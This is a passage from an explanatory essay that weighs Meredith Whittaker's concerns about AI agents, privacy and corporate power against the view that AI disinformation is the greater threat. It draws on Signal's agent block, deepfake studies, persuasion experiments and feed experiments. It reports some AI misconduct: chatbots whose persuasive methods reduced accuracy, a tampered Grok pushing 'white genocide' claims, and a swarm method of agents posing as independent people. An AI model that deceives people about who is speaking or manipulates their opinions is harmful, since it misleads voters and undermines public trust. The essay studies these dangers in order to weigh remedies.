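By June 2026 Whittaker was calling Microsoft's Copilot agents a "backdoor" to private data. She objected that such agents need access to messages, calendars and credit cards, according to *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026).

### What can Signal do about it?

On 20 November 2026, Signal announced that it was blocking the AI agents built into phones. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) called the spread of agents through operating systems an "existential threat" to the app. On iPhones running iOS 27, Signal now prevents all screenshots of its chats unless the user changes a setting. On Android, it does so when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Signal had taken a similar step against Recall on Windows in May 2025.

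Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the block as "a useful new barrier". It has several gaps, most of which Whittaker acknowledges:

- Signal has found no reliable way to block screenshots on Macs.
- An agent might read messages from files stored on the device, without looking at the screen.
- If one member of a group chat turns the protection off or uses a Mac, an agent on that person's device may read everyone's messages.
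- Agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse, can use permissions that exist to help disabled people operate their devices.

The block also prevents users from taking ordinary screenshots while it is on. When Signal blocked Recall, it warned that some screen readers and magnifiers for visually impaired people might stop working properly.

Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple way to block agents from an app entirely, and to document what the agents do with data. Signal's engineers have spent months trying to work out how the agents handle data by examining phones, so even their account may be incomplete. She says Google and Apple are discussing the problem with Signal. Apple has added a setting in iOS 27.2 that lets users exclude chosen apps from Siri, but Google offers no per-app setting for Gemini's automatic screen reading.

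The dispute is good evidence that a few companies can change the conditions under which everyone else's software runs. Signal has excellent encryption but still has to ask three companies for help to keep its promise to users. The dispute is weaker evidence about surveillance advertising, because Apple and Microsoft make most of their money from devices, software and services, yet their assistants raise the same problem as Google's. Whittaker does not allege in her post that any of the three companies uses captured Signal messages to target advertisements. Her warning doesn't depend on that, because a thief or a government could also want copies of the messages.

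### Does AI need surveillance at all?

Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal, now runs a chatbot called Confer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* that he says only users can read their conversations.

This is harder with a chatbot than with a messaging app. Signal's servers only pass messages on, but a chatbot's servers have to process the words to answer them. Confer runs its model in a sealed part of the computer's processor, which is designed to keep out even the people who operate the machine. The user's device encrypts the question, and the sealed part decrypts it and sends back an encrypted answer.

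Marlinspike says that the big AI companies could also build a private service, although ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are not private now. If he is right, these companies read and keep conversations by choice. Confer is a counterexample to any claim that people cannot use AI without being watched. It does not refute the claims about origin and dependence, because a private service still needs a trained model, advanced chips and a data centre.

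Whittaker has another reservation about this kind of technology, which engineers call confidential computing. She writes that operating system companies that use it for their agents still have "the power to determine the extent of privacy guarantees". This means they can also withdraw the privacy they offer.

Marlinspike also points to a motive for surveillance unrelated to advertising. AI companies score what users type for signs of misuse and send the worst cases to human reviewers, which he calls "a machinery of mass surveillance". He would monitor the models for bad tendencies instead of monitoring the users. That would not catch every misuse, since a well-behaved model may still help a person whose purpose it has misunderstood. But the surveillance he describes occurs at companies that sell no advertisements, so a ban on surveillance advertising would not stop it.

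### What if AI works better than Whittaker thinks?

Whittaker usually describes AI's abilities as modest. In 2024 she said companies were "promising God and delivering email prompts", though she added that AI was "not a useless technology" and that models were good at recognising patterns. In 2026 she said she used AI only for limited formatting work and never for thinking or writing, according to *Signal Chief Says AI Assistants Want The Keys To Your Private Life*.

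Her remarks fit a common view that language models produce a plausible average of what people have written. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so its answers should resemble typical writing. On this view, it can draft a passable email but is unlikely to produce anything both new and correct.

That description no longer fits the best models. In November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One of the proofs passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Averaging earlier attempts would not have solved these problems, because all of those attempts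 had failed. The models can do this partly because developers now train them by rewarding correct answers as well as by having them imitate text.

The description may still hold for some work that nobody can check so strictly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. But programming is checkable and commercially important. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) reports translating a program of about 535,000 lines into Rust in eleven days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

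Some of Whittaker's conclusions depend on AI being mediocre. She told Nolan that agents offer consumers "yawn-inducing conveniences" that may not be worth the loss of privacy. A reasonable person might accept that loss for an agent that saves them a day's work each week. Her 2024 prediction is also weaker if businesses find models useful enough to pay their full cost. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, by Mowshowitz's figures.

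Whittaker's warning about concentration becomes more serious if AI works well. If AI can do a large share of a hospital's or a government's work, its suppliers can affect how those institutions operate, and the institutions will find it harder to leave. Control of AI would matter much less if it were only useful for minor tasks such as writing mediocre emails.

Capable agents also make the privacy problem worse, because people have more reason to give them access to everything. Falling model prices worsen it too. A company or government that holds millions of private messages once needed people to read them, which limited how many it could examine. A cheap model that can interpret messages removes most of that limit.

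## Why does Whittaker rank disinformation second, and what do others answer?

In 2024 Miah Hammond-Errey, who hosts the podcast Technology and Security, asked Whittaker about AI's threat to that year's elections. Whittaker said that deepfakes and disinformation were a real threat and worth discussing. But she thought the discussion often missed "the forest for the trees" because it concentrated on how to tell whether a particular image or recording was genuine. Later in the interview she called the concentration of power in the AI industry her central concern.

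### Her reasons

Whittaker starts with how people come across a fake: "We don't just stumble across a deepfake on the street." People see it because a platform's software shows it to them. That software uses AI to predict which posts will hold each user's attention, and the platform can sell more advertising the longer people stay. Checking whether one video is genuine doesn't change how the software ranks the next one.

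She also sees AI as "a symptom of a larger set of problems" in democracy rather than as something that is eroding it. She said that five platforms, four of them under US jurisdiction, dominate the world's information and have taken the income newspapers relied on, and that American candidates depend on very rich donors. She added that one conglomerate, Sinclair, owns what passes for local television in the United States, which is an exaggeration, since Nexstar and other companies own many stations too.

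Whittaker's description of AI as a symptom of concentrated power is hard to reconcile with the rest of her argument, in which AI also makes powerful companies more powerful. The two claims are compatible if AI results from concentrated power and then adds to it. But a deepfake could likewise be a symptom of bitter politics and still make them worse, so calling AI a symptom does not show that disinformation should rank second.

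Her other reason is that she objects to the proposed remedies. In Al Jazeera's *AI and Surveillance Capitalism* (2024), a conversation with the disinformation researcher Camille François, Whittaker criticised the UK's Online Safety Act, saying that such laws take the giant platforms as given and let governments, or organisations they choose, help decide what people may say. The Act also allows the regulator to order services to search private messages for child sexual abuse material, which an end-to-end encrypted service cannot do without creating a way around its encryption. Whittaker pointed out that some US states ban books and have criminalised abortion, and she feared that such governments would use new surveillance powers against women seeking health care. Constantin reports her saying that Signal would leave the European Union before it weakened its encryption.

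The Online Safety Act is an imperfect example, because most of it concerns illegal material and children's safety. Requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI in advertisements does not give the state access to anyone's messages.

### When the chatbot is the source

Whittaker connects the two dangers. She told Hammond-Errey that chatbots often give answers without sources and may answer the same question differently for different people. A handful of companies control them and could put a "finger on the scale", which she said could result in "mass disinformation capabilities that are opaque and unaccountable". Unlike readers of a slanted newspaper, who all see the same front page, a chatbot's users cannot see what it told other people.

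In one such case, in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed because the answers were so odd, and a subtler change might have lasted much longer.

Ordinary errors are less common than Whittaker's remarks suggest. She said that these systems were unsuitable wherever accuracy matters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which accuracy on when, where and how to vote was mostly between 92 and 95%, though lower in Spanish. An error rate of one in twenty still matters when the question is where to vote, and these tests would not detect a slant for or against a candidate.

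Estimates of how many people rely on such answers differ. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But search engines also show AI summaries to people who never asked for them. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by American political consultants in which about two in five respondents had received election details that way. Campaign groups have begun trying to influence the models' answers about their candidates.

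### What would she do instead?

Whittaker's main proposals are to ban surveillance advertising, split the companies that own computing infrastructure from the services that run on it (structural separation), and create publicly governed alternatives. People who put disinformation first more often propose provenance labels, which record where a file came from and whether AI made it, or rules about what platforms may carry.

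| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on surveillance advertising | Companies would lose a major reason to track people | Platforms could still sell other advertisements and profit from holding attention |
| Structural separation | One company could no longer own both the data centres and the services that depend on them | Each service could rank posts as before |
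| Public alternatives | People could use services that do not need to make a profit | Most users' friends and audiences would still be on the old platforms |
| Provenance labels | Viewers could check a file's origin | Misleading captions on real footage, and the ranking of posts |
| Content rules | Platforms would have to remove or label some material | The platforms' ownership and business model |

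None of Whittaker's three remedies acts directly on the ranking software that she blames for spreading falsehoods. Banning surveillance advertising would reduce the data available to that software, but a platform that shows everyone the same advertisement still earns more if people scroll for longer. The ban would also have a limited effect on AI companies whose revenue comes mainly from customer payments.

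She argues that even a moderate reading of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation could support the ban on surveillance advertising. The regulation has applied since 2018 without ending the practice, so courts or regulators would have to adopt her reading. Public alternatives are expensive to run, with Signal alone costing about $50 million a year. She also wants executives to be personally liable for their companies' conduct.

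Whittaker has little faith that legislators will do any of this unprompted. At *The Futurist Summit*, a Washington Post event in 2023, she said the best AI regulation so far had come from the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike and won limits on how film studios use AI.

Labels and content rules face obstacles too. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, notes that labelling a message as AI-made can make it less persuasive, though AI remains good at persuading people. Most US state laws on political deepfakes require only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Courts have usually found stricter laws too broad or unnecessary, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Political deepfakes and elections*.

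### François's case for putting out fires

François answered Whittaker face to face and agreed with much of what she said. She too wanted platforms that did not depend on surveillance. They differed mainly on timing. François works on online safety, where, she said, existing dangers to elections or to children need attention at once. She was developing open-source tools so that safety teams at different companies would not each have to start from nothing.

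François's experience explains her emphasis. Around 2015 she was helping journalists and human rights activists whose phones governments had hacked. They told her that something harmful was also happening on social media and seemed related to the hacking. She and others used cybersecurity methods to investigate networks of fake accounts set up to threaten these people, and could sometimes work out who was responsible. The technology companies took the problem seriously only after Russia used such accounts in the 2016 US election.

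This is a good argument against waiting, because breaking up a company can take a decade in court and a journalist who receives death threats needs help this week. Whittaker did not object to such work, but said the usual solutions did not go far enough. The weakness of François's approach is that it often depends on the companies' goodwill. The American Prospect reports that by 2026 Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, was urging platforms to renew the election safety commitments they had made only two years earlier.

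### Maria Ressa and the AI swarms

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, was one of the people François had tried to protect. She introduced the Al Jazeera conversation but did not debate Whittaker in it. In her Nobel lecture, she had argued that without facts there is no truth, without truth there is no trust, and without trust there is no shared reality or democracy.

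Ressa's view of the causes is close to Whittaker's. In a June 2024 talk published by Poynter (2024), she blamed the design of the platforms, which she said had learned that lies, fear and anger keep people scrolling. She cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology finding that lies spread six times faster on social media. That figure comes from a narrower result, that true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

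Ressa's view implies a serious objection to Whittaker's ranking. A democracy needs voters and legislators who can agree on what a company has done before it can ban surveillance advertising or break the company up. If disinformation prevents that agreement, it has to be dealt with first, even by someone who cares mostly about corporate power. Whittaker told Hammond-Errey that "this is not a contest of ideas" but "a contest of power," so she would probably reply that agreement is not enough.

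Ressa is also one of the 22 authors of a paper about AI swarms, groups of AI agents that pose as many independent people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how one might work:

1. An operator creates thousands of personas, each with a lasting identity and a memory.
2. The agents study an online community and learn its slang, beliefs and loyalties.
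3. They promote the same idea in different words and like one another's posts.
4. They see which versions get a response, and adjust.
5. Real members conclude that people like them hold this opinion, and some adopt it.

Older networks of fake accounts were detectable because they posted identical text at the same moment. A swarm doesn't have to do this. It can also deceive people without posting any fake images or false statements, by misleading them about who is speaking.

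The authors do not mention Whittaker, but their priorities differ from hers. They ask "not how to dismantle platforms, but how to fortify them". They propose constant monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with public audits, and ways for users to prove they are human without giving a name. Because the monitoring looks for coordination rather than judging what people say, it partly answers Whittaker's fear of censorship. The authors concede that governments could misuse such mandates and that identity checks could endanger dissidents. They also share part of her diagnosis, noting that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures from which platforms earn money.

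Their warning is mostly a projection. They report that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran by hand, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a paper about Africa, still described infiltration by swarms as "a plausible scenario". The mechanism has some experimental support. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that agents could change which shared conventions a group of people settled on. But the experiment used neutral, non-political material and a simpler network than people have in real life.

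A smaller operation has already worked for a time. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, but it would have had no accounts to examine if the operatives had run an open-weight model on their own computers. A concentrated industry is easier to police in this respect, which is a problem for Whittaker's side of the argument.

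### What did the election deepfakes do?

The best-known evidence for ranking AI disinformation lower is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in a database of AI use in 2024 elections around the world and report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

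For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, and it never exceeded a few hundred dollars. Fakes made without AI were also seven times as common as AI-made ones in one collection of known falsehoods about the US election. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a real speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. As Whittaker's argument implies, a label for AI-made media would not have applied to it.

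Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar ranking to Whittaker's for a different reason. She emphasises the platforms' software, while they emphasise demand, arguing that people look for claims that fit what they already believe, so a larger supply mostly reaches the already convinced. They acknowledge that the database may have missed many cases and that their reasoning may fit best where parties are evenly matched and voters already have all the partisan material they want.

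*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes part of their explanation. It finds that political consultants and influencers often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If so, campaigns could abandon the restraint they showed in 2024 once they stop fearing these consequences.

By 2026 campaigns had become much bolder. By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-made advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua. After the vote, *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere* (Wright, 2026) reported an estimate of $169 million for Republicans and their allies alone. One advertisement showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Celebrate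 9/11".

So the 78 cases from 2024 are no longer evidence that political deepfakes are rare. But the new figures measure spending, and an expensive advertisement may not change any votes. The figures also include advertisements in which AI only improved the pictures. The finding that fakes were always cheap to make still applies, but Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, says AI gives propagandists a new advantage because they can keep altering a post until one version gets past a platform's moderators.

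Fakes can also do harm when nobody believes them. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt real footage. A politician caught on camera can then call the recording a deepfake. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this danger, but their count of fakes does not measure it.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

Conversations with chatbots affect opinions more than the deepfake evidence might suggest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average to one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The researchers measured the effect by comparing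 the average rating with that of a control group that had no such conversation.

The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. In the first experiment, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when told to give plenty of facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

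In one study, giving a model information about the person added less than half a point on average, so personal data was not the main source of its persuasive power. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These findings weaken the case for a link between surveillance and manipulation, though neither study gave the AI years of a person's searches and purchases.

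Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that ten times as much compute would make a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training a small open-weight model to choose persuasive replies raised its score from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Someone with a good computer could therefore build a very persuasive chatbot without a big company's resources. This supports the people who worry most about disinformation, because breaking up the largest firms would not remove the danger.

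The researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot, however, whereas a propagandist would have to find an audience. Companies whose chatbots have hundreds of millions of users already have one, so the same experiments also make Whittaker's warning about a finger on the scale more plausible.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion about candidates as well as issues. Their chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. But the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and it is uncertain whether people would react the same way during a real campaign.

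### What happens when researchers change the feed?

If Whittaker is right to focus on platforms, changing what their software shows should affect people's politics. Guess and colleagues tested this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months they gave thousands of users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Whittaker's claim that the software keeps people hooked. But they saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not change significantly.

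Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Participants' feelings about the opposing party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back, apparently because people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced to them.

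These results support Whittaker's view that a platform can influence politics without hosting deepfakes. They provide little evidence about concentration itself, since a small platform could rank posts in the same way. But the experiments do show that a company's control of a platform affects how researchers can study it. Guess and colleagues needed the cooperation of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, while Piccardi and colleagues found a method that did not require X's permission.

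All these experiments follow individuals for days or months. Concentrated power would do much of its damage through institutions, for example when a legislature drops a bill or a newspaper closes. Political groups with ties to the AI industry had spent $43.3 million on 2026 congressional races by July, hoping to influence future regulation, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). Nobody has measured how many votes in Congress that money will change. Researchers also cannot randomly assign countries different numbers of dominant technology companies, as they can assign people to a chatbot or a feed.
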